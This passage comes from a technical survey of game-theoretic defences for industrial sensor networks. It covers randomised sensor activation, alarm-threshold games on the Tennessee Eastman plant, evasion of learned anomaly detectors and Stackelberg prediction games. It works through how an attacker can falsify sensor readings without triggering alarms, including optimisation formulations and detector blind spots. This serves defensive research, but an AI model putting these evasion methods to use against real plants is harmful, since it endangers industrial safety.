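| 39 | 9 | 19.24 | 19.73 | 3% |
| 57 | 6 | 70.88 | 73.07 | 3% |
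| 89 | 21 | 51.00 | 52.20 | 2% |
| 118 | 2 | 31.60 | 32.61 | 3% |
| 2,383 | 3 | 836.16 | 842.34 | 0.7% |

The equilibrium gives the best payoff on every grid, but mostly by a very small margin, and payoffs vary between trials by much more than that margin. An operator who chose uniformly at random would lose only a few percent.

The comparison leaves out the more important alternative of using one fixed set of sensors. For the small grid, we can roughly estimate how that would perform. The values ranged from 0 to 10, so if they averaged 5, the five transformers were worth about 25 together. With equal probabilities, the attacked sensor is switched off three times in four, and three quarters of 25 is 18.75, almost exactly the reported payoff. This suggests that hitting the active set destroys nearly all its value, so a fixed set that the attacker could see would be worth very little. Most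 of the benefit would then come from switching at all rather than from fine-tuning the probabilities.

The operator can also do without secrecy by keeping on two sets of sensors that don't overlap. Disabling one sensor then always leaves a complete set working, even if the attacker sees which sensors are on. On the small grid, this takes six active sensors instead of three. The paper cites maintenance costs as the reason for not running all the sensors, so hiding is a cheaper substitute for the kind of redundancy that Laszka and colleagues built into their traffic sensors. Neither hiding nor redundancy would help against an attacker who could disable one sensor in every set.

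### Seeing the defence through noise

A sensor that is switched on sends data, and an attacker inside the network might notice. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), Conitzer asks what a defender should do when the attacker can observe some aspects of the defence but not others. This description fits a system where the attacker can see which sensors are installed but not which are switched on. The boundary between what the attacker can and can't see may also be unclear.

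In *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) study a game where the follower knows exactly how likely the leader is to choose each action, and sees her chosen action through noise. They prove that the leader's loss is at least what it would be in the Nash equilibrium, where the follower learns nothing about the chosen action, and at most what it would be in the pure Stackelberg equilibrium, where he sees it perfectly.

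Suppose a target has two routes, one of which has a perfect sensor, and the defender loses 1 if the attacker gets through. If the defender chooses the sensor's route by a fair coin flip and the attacker learns nothing about the result, the average loss is 0.5. If the attacker gets a tip about the sensor's position that is right three times in four, and takes the other route, the average loss rises to 0.75. With a perfect tip, it is 1.

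The best probabilities may also change with the leak. In one of the games that Athanasakos and Perlaza plot, the leader loses 8 or -2 if she plays her first action, depending on the follower's reply, and -6 or 2 if she plays her second. With a leak, she moves towards the second action because she loses less when the follower recognises it. With no leak, she plays the first action about 44 percent of the time and loses 0.22 on average. If the follower learns her action correctly three times in four, she should play the first only about 21 percent of the time, and her average loss rises to 1.16. With a perfect leak, she always plays the second and loses 2.

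The attacker may also be unsure of the probabilities themselves if he has to estimate them from past behaviour. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), one type of attacker learns the defence from how often he has seen each deployment, and the defender uses this to shape his beliefs. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the ideal Stackelberg mixture can do badly against a follower who has seen only a limited number of draws from it.

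The payoff table from the opening section illustrates this danger, which does not arise in zero-sum games. The leader wants the follower to play R, and he does so if he believes she plays D at least half the time. If she plays D with probability 0.51 and he judges by 100 past draws, there is about a 38 percent chance that he sees D fewer than 50 times and plays L instead. Her average payoff then drops from 3.49 to about 2.73. If she plays D with probability 0.6, he makes this mistake less than 2 percent of the time and she gets about 3.37 on average.

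Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that noise can do more damage than this to a leader who wants to be seen. In the same table, a leader who visibly commits to D gets 3, against 2 when both move at once. Suppose the follower sees her choice correctly 99 times in 100 and expects her to play D for certain. If he sees U, he assumes it is an error and still plays R. But then she can switch to U without changing his response and get 4, so he can't expect D for certain. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is U and L, which gives her 2, the same as if he had seen nothing, so 1% noise removes the whole advantage of moving first.

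The example with the bait has the same weakness. If the attacker attacks because it believes the defender monitors the route 49 percent of the time, the defender would do better to monitor it all the time, which gives a payoff of 3 instead of 0.96. An attacker who can't check the probabilities has good reason to expect this and stay away. A random draw that outsiders can't see is a commitment only if they can tell over time that the operator keeps to the probabilities.

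Bagwell's conclusion depends on pure strategies. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. In the table, the leader plays D with probability 0.99 and U with probability 0.01. A follower who sees U can no longer dismiss it, because a real U is now exactly as likely as a misread D. He is therefore indifferent after seeing U and plays R about 49 percent of the time, while after seeing D he always plays R. This strategy makes the leader indifferent as well, and she gets about 2.99.

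The game has other equilibria, including the pure one that gives her 2, so the reply holds only if there is a reason to expect the favourable one. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the favourable equilibrium. More generally, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996) that at least one outcome of the game without noise survives approximately when the noise is small, for generic payoffs.

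The kind of noise also matters. In Bagwell's model, every signal is possible after every action, so the follower can always attribute an unexpected signal to error. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, study two firms that choose quantities. The follower's reading of the leader's quantity can be wrong only by a limited amount, so he can rule out quantities far from the one he sees. If the limit is small enough, the leader gets almost her full Stackelberg payoff in every sequential equilibrium, which requires sensible behaviour even after unexpected signals. For an infrastructure operator, a sensor that the attacker can misplace by a few metres is a safer commitment than one he might not notice.

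Making observation costly for the follower has an effect similar to noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's action leaves the players with the same payoffs as if the action were unobservable. A follower who is sure of the leader's action has no reason to pay to observe it, and the leader can then choose a different one. The leader's advantage from moving first returns if the players are less than fully rational. It can also survive if the follower chooses how much to spend on a more precise signal, which *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) proves for contests with a mixed equilibrium.

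People don't seem to reason their way to Bagwell's result. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had participants play three versions of a game like his, with signals of different quality. Experienced players' choices did not support his prediction, but gave some support to the mixed equilibrium in which the leader keeps most of her advantage.

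## Setting alarm thresholds in a chemical plant

A chemical plant can't switch its sensors on and off at random, because its controllers need the readings to keep the process stable. Ghafouri and colleagues study a game in which every sensor is on, the attacker knows the whole system, and the defender chooses only the alarm thresholds. Each threshold sets how far a reading may stray from the value predicted from other sensors before the alarm sounds. A low threshold limits how much the attacker can change a reading without setting off the alarm, but it also causes more false alarms.

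### How far an attacker can shift a reading

Let $y$ be the true readings and $\tilde y$ the readings that the plant receives during an attack. The attacker picks a critical sensor $c$, one whose reading a controller uses to keep the plant safe, and makes that reading as low as he can:

$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \tilde y_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad
\begin{aligned}
&|\tilde y_s - f_s(\tilde y_{-s})| \le \tau_s && \text{for every } s \in D,\\
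&|\tilde y_s - y_s| \le \eta_s && \text{for every } s,\\
&\|\tilde y - y\|_0 \le B.
\end{aligned}$$

$D$ is the set of sensors that have an alarm. The first condition keeps every alarm silent, including those on sensors the attacker hasn't touched. The second limits the change at each sensor $s$ to $\eta_s$, since a simple range check might catch an absurd value. If the plant has no such check, $\eta_s$ is infinite. The third limits the number of altered readings to the attack budget $B$. The attacker solves the problem for each critical sensor in turn and attacks the one whose reading he can shift the furthest. He uses the same method to push a reading up.

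Suppose sensors 1 and 2 predict each other, their average predicts sensor 3, and all three readings agree before the attack. Every alarm threshold is 1. An attacker who controls sensors 1 and 2 wants to raise the reading of sensor 1 as far as possible without triggering an alarm. If he adds $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to the two readings, he avoids the alarms on sensors 1 and 2 when $|\delta_1 - \delta_2| \le 1$, and the alarm on sensor 3 when $|\delta_1 + \delta_2|/2 \le 1$. His best attack adds 1.5 to sensor 1 and 0.5 to sensor 2. If he controlled only sensor 1, he could add at most 1.

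Lowering the threshold on sensor 3 to 0.5 cuts the largest shift to 1, and the attacker then gains nothing from controlling sensor 2. Sensor 3 is honest throughout. Its alarm protects sensor 1 because raising the other two readings together also raises the prediction for sensor 3. In this example the largest shift is

$$\tau_3 + \tfrac12 \min(\tau_1, \tau_2),$$

so lowering the threshold on sensor 1 itself to 0.5 would have left the attacker a shift of 1.25. The most useful alarm to tighten isn't necessarily the one on the sensor under attack.

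### Computing the attack

Ghafouri and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard. They encode in it the known hard problem of finding a given number of nodes in a network, no two of which share a link. They design the predictors so that the attacker can move the critical reading far enough only by altering sensors that correspond to such a group of nodes. These predictors count altered readings and check for links, so they look nothing like a trained model, and the proof doesn't cover linear regression. In slides from the same year, Ghafouri and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard for linear regression too.

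With linear predictors, $f_s(y_{-s}) = w_s^\top y_{-s} + b_s$, each alarm condition turns into two linear inequalities, and only the budget is awkward. Ghafouri and colleagues give each sensor a variable $\alpha_s$ that equals 1 if the attacker alters the sensor and 0 if he doesn't. The budget then becomes

$$|\tilde y_s - y_s| \le M\alpha_s \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad \sum_s \alpha_s \le B,$$

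where $M$ is a number larger than any change the attacker could want. A sensor with $\alpha_s = 0$ has to keep its true reading. This is a mixed-integer linear program, and standard software solves such programs exactly, though in the worst case it can take a very long time.

The worst-case difficulty of the attacker's problem should give a defender little reassurance. Once the attacker has chosen which sensors to alter, the rest of the problem is an ordinary linear program. The plant in the experiment has 41 sensors, so an attacker who can alter a given critical sensor and four others has 91,390 groups to choose from, few enough for a computer to try them all.

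A neural network's alarm conditions are nonlinear, so the linear program no longer applies directly. The attacker replaces each network with its best linear approximation at the current readings, solves the linear problem with a limit on how far the readings may move, and checks the answer against the real networks. If an alarm would sound, he halves the limit and solves again; otherwise, he moves to the new readings and approximates the networks again there.

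For example, suppose a network predicts sensor 2 as the square of sensor 1, both readings are 1, and only sensor 2 has an alarm, with a threshold of 0.5. The attacker controls sensor 1 and wants to raise it. The square has a slope of 2 at 1, so a linear approximation allows a rise of 0.25. But the square of 1.25 is about 1.56, which differs from sensor 2's reading by more than 0.5 and would set off the alarm. If the step is limited to 0.2, sensor 1 rises to 1.2, whose square is 1.44, and the alarm stays silent. Further steps bring sensor 1 close to the highest reading that avoids the alarm, which is $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22.

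With many sensors, this search can stop at an attack that no small change improves, even though a very different attack would do more damage. The shift it finds for a neural network is therefore a lower bound on the largest shift an attacker could cause, while the shift found for a linear model is the exact maximum.

### Tightening some alarms and loosening others

Write $D_c(\tau)$ for the shift that the best attack on critical sensor $c$ achieves over a test period, and $F(\tau)$ for the number of false alarms on all sensors in the same period. The defender starts from baseline thresholds $\bar\tau$, chosen without any attacker in mind, and solves

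$$\min_{\tau}\ \max_{c}\ D_c(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\tau) \le F(\bar\tau) + \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a small allowance for extra false alarms. Without this cap, the defender would set every threshold to zero and the alarm would never stop. The cap doesn't depend on what the attacker does, so the game is still zero-sum, and it makes no difference how the attacker breaks ties.

Ghafouri and colleagues look for good thresholds by repeated adjustment. They compute the best attack on each critical sensor, then lower the threshold on the sensor with the largest shift and raise it on the sensor with the smallest, just enough to keep the total number of false alarms the same. Then they compute the attacks again. If the largest shift has grown, they undo the change and try a smaller one. They stop when the adjustments no longer help.

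This heuristic isn't guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium, and there is no bound on how far it might fall short of one. It also considers only two kinds of change, which is a limitation because the alarms interact.

The three-sensor example has a better solution that the heuristic could easily miss. Sensors 1 and 2 have the same residual, the gap between them, so their alarms always sound together and the defender needs only one. Suppose that by chance this gap exceeds 1 in one reading out of 100, and that sensor 3 strays from its prediction by more than 0.5 equally often but almost never by more than 1. The defender then starts with two false alarms per 100 readings. If the defender switches off the alarm on sensor 1 and lowers the threshold on sensor 3 to 0.5, the count stays at two and the largest shift falls from 1.5 to 1. A heuristic that identified sensor 1 as the most affected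 would lower the threshold on sensor 1 instead.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016), puts a price on false alarms instead of capping them. The operator pays for an investigation each time an alarm sounds. A higher threshold means fewer investigations but lets an attack run longer before it triggers an alarm. The attacker chooses when to start, and the defender minimises the combined cost of investigations and undetected damage. Ghafouri (2018), in *Resilient Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, solves this game with dynamic programming and applies it to the contamination of water networks. A cap is probably easier for a plant manager to specify, because the pricing approach requires estimating the cost of an undetected explosion.

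*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) describes an extension of the priced game to attackers who falsify sensors without setting off the alarm. The same researchers had already proved that an optimal fixed threshold exists in that game and found conditions under which it is unique. The heuristic for many interacting alarms has no such theoretical support.

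### The Tennessee Eastman experiment

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. Gases react to form two liquid products, which pass through a condenser, a separator and a stripper. The simulation has 41 measurements and 12 control inputs. Five critical sensors measure the quantities that have safety limits: the pressure, temperature and liquid level in the reactor, and the liquid levels in the separator and the stripper. In one simulated attack on the sensors, the reactor pressure passed its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals within about two hours.

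Ghafouri and colleagues simulated 72 hours of operation from each of 20 starting states, which gave them about 7.5 million data points. They used this data to train a detector for each of the five critical sensors. Each detector's inputs were the other 36 sensors and the nine control inputs that vary.

This design has a weakness because none of the five detectors checks the 36 other sensors directly. An attacker can alter those sensors freely as long as the five predictions still match the critical readings. If the detectors are linear and he controls one critical sensor and five of the others, the four remaining critical sensors impose four conditions on his changes to those five. He can therefore usually find a combination that leaves the other four predictions unchanged but shifts the prediction for his own critical sensor. Doubling all the changes doubles the shift, so only the limits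 $\eta_s$ on individual sensors can bound it.

The neural networks predicted the critical readings more accurately than linear regression did, but they often let the attacker shift those readings further, sometimes much further. Ensembles that averaged a neural network with a linear model also tended to be worse than the linear model alone. The neural networks may be even more vulnerable than these results show, because the step-by-step search used to attack them may not have found the worst possible attacks.

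A more accurate predictor has smaller residuals in normal operation, so the defender can set tighter thresholds, but it can still give less protection if the attacker can move the prediction. Suppose a detector predicts a critical sensor's reading from one other sensor, which the attacker can alter by up to 10. He can then shift the critical reading by the threshold plus 10 times the slope of the prediction without raising an alarm. With a threshold of 2 and a slope of 0.1, the shift is 3. A more accurate detector with a threshold of 1 and a slope of 0.5 allows a shift of 6. Training improves accuracy but doesn't penalise a steep slope, and a neural network can be steep in more ways than a simpler model. Ghafouri and colleagues compare their result with the known fragility of image classifiers but don't test what causes it.

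The defender was allowed one false alarm an hour in total, and the starting thresholds divided these alarms among the detectors. The attacker could shift the stripper level the most and the reactor temperature the least, so the heuristic began by tightening the threshold for the stripper level and loosening the one for the reactor temperature. After further rounds, the largest shift the attacker could cause was well below the baseline, with no increase in total false alarms.

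This test used only linear regression, so it doesn't show whether better thresholds would also help neural networks, which are more exploitable. An operator who can choose between the two models might do best to use linear regression with tuned thresholds, even though its predictions are less accurate.

The objective also treats equal shifts at different sensors as equally bad. An overheated reactor may be far more dangerous than an overfull stripper, in which case loosening the temperature alarm to protect the stripper is a bad tradeoff. The defender could fix this without changing the method by multiplying each shift by an estimate of the harm it does.

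One false alarm an hour is also a generous allowance. The simulation takes a step every 36 seconds, so that is a false alarm in about 1 percent of steps, or 24 a day. A control room that tolerates fewer false alarms needs higher thresholds, which let larger attacks go undetected.

### Choosing the sensors as well

Thresholds offer limited protection if too few sensors can be checked against each other. In the three-sensor example, suppose the defender adds a fourth sensor that should always equal sensor 1, with a threshold of 1. An attacker who can alter two sensors can then raise sensor 1 by at most 1, which limits the attack as much as halving the threshold on sensor 3 would. The new sensor adds some false alarms.

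Li, Koutsoukos and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Adversarial gaussian process regression in Sensor Networks*, give the defender this second choice. Their detector uses Gaussian process regression, which the traffic case introduced, and so each prediction comes with a standard deviation. On a poster about the work, Li and colleagues set the alarm to sound when a reading falls outside a confidence interval around its prediction, that is, when

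$$|y_i - \mu_i(y_{-i})| > z_i\,\sigma_i(y_{-i}).$$

The defender chooses the confidence level, which determines $z_i$. At 95 percent it is 1.96.

This kind of alarm tolerates more error when the model's prediction is more uncertain. That should reduce false alarms, but it may also give the attacker something new to exploit. In the traffic case the uncertainty did not depend on the readings, but here the regression takes the other sensors' readings as inputs, and its uncertainty grows when they look unlike its training data. An attacker could therefore use unusual values for the readings he controls to widen the interval as well as move its centre. Doubling the standard deviation would double the error the alarm tolerates.

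The attacker's problem is otherwise the same as in Ghafouri and colleagues' work, and Li and colleagues solve it in much the same way, with local linear approximations. The defender moves first, choosing both the sensor placement and the confidence levels. The defender minimises a weighted combination of the false-alarm rate and the impact of the attack, instead of capping false alarms. This lets the defender accept more false alarms when doing so greatly reduces the attack's impact, but someone has to choose the weight, and the two quantities have no natural common unit. Li and colleagues search for the placement with a randomised greedy algorithm, and use Tennessee Eastman data with the reactor pressure as the attacker's target.

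### Attacks on learned detectors since 2018

Later work on the same simulated plant confirms that a detector that catches faults well may still miss attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* tested three neural networks trained on Tennessee Eastman data against six kinds of attack and found the networks highly vulnerable. In *A robust hybrid framework combining deductive temporal logic* (2025), detection of ordinary faults scored about 0.99 out of 1, with seven false alarms in 24 hours. Replay attacks feed the operator old recordings of normal readings and require no knowledge of the detector. The score for detecting them was below 0.10 until the designers combined logical rules with a learned model, which raised it to 0.70.

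The attacker in the 2018 game knows everything, but more recent experiments suggest that an attacker can succeed knowing much less. In *FEVA-ICS*, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on two public datasets from water systems. Their attacker doesn't know what kind of model he faces. He alters some readings, watches whether the detector raises an alert, and adjusts, while keeping the values physically plausible. Ten of the detectors caught almost none of the intrusions under this attack. One neural network that had classified 99.7 percent of the original data correctly now got every case wrong, including normal readings that the attacker had altered to cause false alarms.

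Ghosh and colleagues credit two detectors with some robustness, but one doesn't deserve it because it must have flagged everything as an attack. It caught every intrusion, but its accuracy and precision were both 12 percent. The other, a neural network that smooths its inputs first, caught 98 percent of the intrusions, but nearly three quarters of its alarms were false.

Access to the detector's answers is still a strong assumption, because an attacker who experiments on a live plant may set off alarms. He could practise on another detector first. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether data altered to fool one detector would also fool another. In three of the four pairings they tried, 74 to 96 percent of the attacks still worked, but in the fourth only 12 percent did. The first detector in that pairing processed several time steps together and the second processed one at a time, so an attacker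 seems to need some idea of how the detector handles time.

The attacker may also need to alter only a few sensors. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports that Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on a water-treatment plant from a neural network by altering an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors. The 2026 paper's own attack changes when the readings arrive but leaves their values unaltered. The attacker's problem above doesn't include changes in timing.

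### Measuring what a detector cannot see

Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, turn the 2018 attacker's question around. Instead of fixing the thresholds and asking how much harm is possible, they ask how much evidence the attacker must show the detector for each unit of harm. For small changes $b$ to the sensors he controls, let $J$ be the matrix that gives the resulting change in the residuals and $u$ the vector that gives the resulting harm. With standardised residuals, their measure is

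$$\Gamma = \min_{u^\top b = 1} \|Jb\|.$$

If $\Gamma$ is zero, some harmful change leaves the residuals unchanged, at least to a first approximation. This is called a blind spot. A defender can compute $\Gamma$ for each group of sensors in about 85 microseconds, without running an attack.

This was tested on data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors, where models predict the condition of four components, such as the pump and the cooler. One detector tracked eight combinations of readings that barely vary in normal operation. It flagged 82.8 percent of random changes to a single sensor. Each audited case paired one component with a group of one to four sensors, and the detector had a blind spot in 64.7 percent of these cases. This is again partly because the attacker can scale and shift each sensor he controls, so four sensors give him eight settings to adjust, which matches the number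 of combinations the detector tracked. When the detector tracked four combinations or fewer, it had a blind spot in at least 98.9 percent of cases. When it tracked all 85 features of the data, it had none.

The same detector can protect one prediction well and another badly. For one pair of sensors, the evidence per unit of harm was about 450 times greater for the component the detector protected best than for the one it protected worst. Tests on random errors can't reveal this, because few random errors point in the harmful direction.

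Chebolu and colleagues also ran full attacks, because a large change may be noticed even where small ones are not. Attacks aimed at a particular component caused a falsely reassuring prediction in 12 to 17 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 percent for attacks that only tried to stay hidden. The alarm still sounded in about half of the aimed attacks. When the attacker designed the changes on substitute models, their typical effect ranged from about a third of the effect achieved with the real models to all of it.

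These results support one part of the 2018 finding, that accuracy is a poor guide to security. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for a different threat, an attacker who contaminates the training data. Among the eleven detectors it compared, strong performance on clean data did not imply robustness.

The other half, that neural networks are more exploitable than linear models, has less support. In Chebolu and colleagues' tests, the linear detector had exact blind spots. Two neural detectors had none, although aimed attacks still exposed between 24 and 39 vulnerable combinations of sensors and component in each round. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, simple models such as decision trees did as badly as neural networks. How exploitable a detector is probably depends more on how many independent checks it makes, and how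 steeply its predictions respond to each input, than on whether it is a neural network.

A defender can also get independent checks by placing sensors better. In a second dataset, on crop yields, Chebolu and colleagues found six harmful blind spots among the 31 possible groups of data sources. A direct check on one source removed four of them, and a check on a second source removed the other two.

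### From the simulator to a real plant

The Tennessee Eastman results come from a simulation, and Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, gives reason to doubt that such results would hold in a real plant. Blakely applied the same kinds of disturbance to a simulated chemical process and to recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium, and compared 11 detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. On the simulator, the classical statistical detectors had a 100 percent detection rate for six of seven disturbances, while the neural detectors reached 89 percent or better for only two. On the recordings from the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural detectors did worst. The detectors ranked similarly in both tests, so a simulator may help an operator choose a detector even if it can't predict how often that detector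 will work.

Blakely's attacker knows how the process behaves and keeps his changes within plausible limits, but he doesn't optimise them against the detector. An attacker who did would presumably evade detection more often, so even the lower detection rates are optimistic. Blakely (2026) suggests in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, slides from an earlier stage of the project, that detectors miss some attacks because they judge the readings at a single time scale, and changes that each look acceptable can add up. Ghafouri and colleagues' detectors check one moment at a time and would have this problem too.

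One possible remedy is a second detector that works differently from the first. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) adds a large pretrained forecaster to a detector built from known physics. The forecaster predicts each sensor's readings from that sensor's history, and in simulations of a power grid it caught attacks designed to evade the first detector. But the simulated attacker doesn't know that the second detector exists. An attacker who did would also have to avoid its alarms. This added constraint can only reduce the damage he does, but finding out by how much requires solving his optimization problem again. The second detector also adds false alarms.

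Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, test a defence against attackers who know it, though their example is a network of connected vehicles. A detector that learns what normal data looks like has a weakness. If an attacker replaces the readings for a car's real path with readings for another path a car could have taken, the data still looks normal, but the error can be enormous. They therefore also compare each reading with a prediction of the path the car is actually on.

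To handle an attacker who knows about this check, they add further processing, work out the worst attack mathematically and choose the settings to counter that attack. Even with many sensors under attack, the worst error was then close to that of a system that knows which sensors to ignore, and accuracy without an attack was only slightly lower. This is closer to the game that Ghafouri and colleagues posed than the plant studies are. Those studies set their thresholds from normal data and then measure how well the detectors perform, so it is still unknown how well a neural detector in a chemical plant can do with thresholds chosen against its own worst attack, a question the 2018 experiment left open.

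## Training a regression model that anticipates altered inputs

Ghafouri and colleagues trained their detectors for accuracy alone and accounted for the attacker afterwards by adjusting the thresholds. A defender can also account for the attacker during training, in which case the defender commits to the model's weights. Brückner and Scheffer formulated this as the Stackelberg prediction game in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011). The defender, whom this literature calls the learner, chooses a prediction model. The attacker sees the model and alters the inputs to make it predict what he wants. A common example is a spammer who rewrites his emails to get past a filter.

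The attacker moves after seeing the trained weights, so he must be altering the inputs that the model receives in use, although some papers on the game describe the altered inputs as training data. The learner has clean past data and simulates the alterations while training.

### How far the attacker moves the prediction

In 2020, Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding found an efficient way to solve one version of the game exactly. In this least-squares version, the model is linear and both players measure errors by their squares. Let $x$ be the true inputs, $y$ the value to predict and $w$ the weights, so that the prediction on honest data is $w \cdot x$. The attacker wants the model to predict $z$, and he chooses altered inputs $\hat x$ to solve

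$$\min_{\hat x}\ (w \cdot \hat x - z)^2 + \gamma\,\|\hat x - x\|^2.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the attacker's penalty for changing the inputs. The game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker's objective includes this penalty but not $y$.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat x - x = \frac{z - w\cdot\hat x}{\gamma}\, w,$$

so he changes each input in proportion to its weight. Multiplying both sides by $w$ and solving for the new prediction gives

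$$w \cdot \hat x = \frac{\gamma\, w \cdot x + \|w\|^2 z}{\gamma + \|w\|^2}.$$

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the attacker's target. The attacker has only one best response, so tie-breaking doesn't matter.

The target's share of the average grows with $\|w\|^2$, so large weights make a model easier to manipulate. For example, let a single sensor's reading and the true value both be 1, let the attacker want a prediction of 2, and let $\gamma = 1$. A model with weight 1 is correct on unaltered data but predicts 1.5 under attack. If ten identical sensors share the weight, with 0.1 each, $\|w\|^2$ falls to 0.1 and the prediction under attack is only 1.09. To move the prediction by a given amount, the attacker now has to move all ten readings by that amount, which incurs ten times the penalty. Duplicate sensors also protected the traffic estimates, but there they replaced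 readings that the attacker had blocked.

### Aiming low on purpose

With one sensor, the learner can still do better than a weight of 1. The prediction under attack is $(w + 2w^2)/(1 + w^2)$, which equals 1 when $w^2 + w - 1 = 0$, or $w \approx 0.618$. The attacker then raises the reading from 1 to 1.618, and the model predicts exactly 1.

In general, the error under attack is

$$w \cdot \hat x - y = \frac{\gamma\,(w \cdot x - y) + \|w\|^2 (z - y)}{\gamma + \|w\|^2}.$$

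The model's prediction error on an altered input is the sum of two terms: its error on the honest input and the shift the attacker causes in its prediction. The total is zero when the two terms cancel. A single set of weights can't make them cancel in every one of many past examples, so the learner minimises the sum of the squared errors.

Ordinary regularisation also favours small weights. Ridge regression, for instance, minimises the squared error on clean data plus a penalty proportional to $\|w\|^2$, mainly to avoid fitting noise. It also spreads weight over duplicate sensors, which gives some incidental protection. But practitioners usually choose the penalty that gives the best accuracy on clean data. The example has no noise, so this would give no penalty and a weight of 1.

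Ridge regression also does not account for the attacker's target. If he wants the model to predict 0 instead of 2, the best weight is 1, and any shrinkage makes the prediction worse. If his target is 0.5, the best weight is 1.618, which is larger than the naive one. The model then overestimates on unaltered data because the learner expects the attacker to pull the prediction down.

### The price when nobody attacks

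If no attack occurs, the model with a weight of 0.618 predicts 0.618, an error of 38 percent. The least-squares game does not account for this case because it assumes that the attacker alters every input.

Suppose instead that the attacker attacks with probability $\beta$. The expected squared error is then $0.25\beta$ for the naive weight of 1 and about $0.146(1-\beta)$ for the weight of 0.618, so the naive weight is better when $\beta$ is below about 0.37. A learner who knows $\beta$ can do better than either. When $\beta = 0.5$, a weight of about 0.74 has an expected squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.073 for 0.618 and 0.125 for 1.

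Attacks on infrastructure are probably far rarer than that, but an error made under attack may do far more harm than an ordinary error of the same size. The learner can account for this by weighting errors under attack more heavily, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$.

### Two good weights and a bad place to start

A second weight, $-1.618$, also satisfies $w^2 + w - 1 = 0$. The attacker responds to this model by lowering the reading from 1 to $-0.618$, and the prediction is again exactly 1. Without an attack, the prediction would be $-1.618$, so this would be a terrible model to install, but the objective has the same value for both weights.

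The weight 0 lies between these two weights, and there the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1. The learner's problem is therefore not convex, and gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error, may go wrong. Starting from $-1$, it ends at $-1.618$. Starting from 5, it increases the weight forever, because the error is largest at about 4.24 and beyond that point the prediction falls towards 2 as the weight grows.

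Problems with one optimisation inside another are NP-hard in general. This one is easier because the attacker's response enters only through $\|w\|^2$. Write $\alpha = \|w\|^2/\gamma$, and let $X$, $y$ and $z$ now stand for all the past inputs, true values and targets together. The total squared error under attack is then

$$\left\|\frac{\alpha z + Xw}{1+\alpha} - y\right\|^2.$$

To test whether any weights achieve a total below some guess $\mu$, the learner can ask whether

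$$\|\alpha z + Xw - (1+\alpha)y\|^2 - \mu(1+\alpha)^2$$

is ever negative while $\|w\|^2/\gamma = \alpha$. Both the expression and the constraint are quadratic. A theorem known as the S-lemma states that the expression is never negative under the constraint exactly when adding some multiple of $\|w\|^2/\gamma - \alpha$ makes it non-negative everywhere. A computer can check this second condition efficiently with a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

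Bishop and colleagues repeatedly guessed a value and solved a semidefinite program to test it, halving the range of possible values each time. In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported that this took about 30 programs per problem in their tests. They showed that one program is enough if the guessed value becomes a variable, then simplified that program into a second-order cone program, which is much quicker to solve.

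With 1,000 examples and 2,000 inputs, the halving method took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. The claimed speed-up of more than 20,000 times compares the cone program with the halving method, but leaves out a matrix decomposition that the cone program needs first. The decomposition took another 0.41 seconds, so the full speed-up is nearer 10,000 times.

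Wang and colleagues also compared prediction errors under attack. One test used the quality scores of 1,599 red wines, with a producer who wants every wine to score at least 6, or at least 8 in a harsher version. Another used 52,397 blog posts, with an attacker who wants the model to predict fewer comments. The exact methods had the lowest average error on both datasets. The comparison included ridge regression on both datasets and Brückner and Scheffer's earlier method on the wines only.

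### Moving the problem onto a sphere

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, found a simpler form of the problem. They replace $w$ and $\alpha$ with

$$u = \frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)}, \qquad a = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

These always satisfy $\|u\|^2 + a^2 = 1$, so each choice of weights corresponds to a point on a sphere. Mapmakers use the same construction, stereographic projection, to flatten a globe. Zero weights sit at the south pole, and very large weights lie close to the north pole. The prediction under attack becomes

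$$\tfrac12\left(z + a z + \sqrt\gamma\; u \cdot x\right),$$

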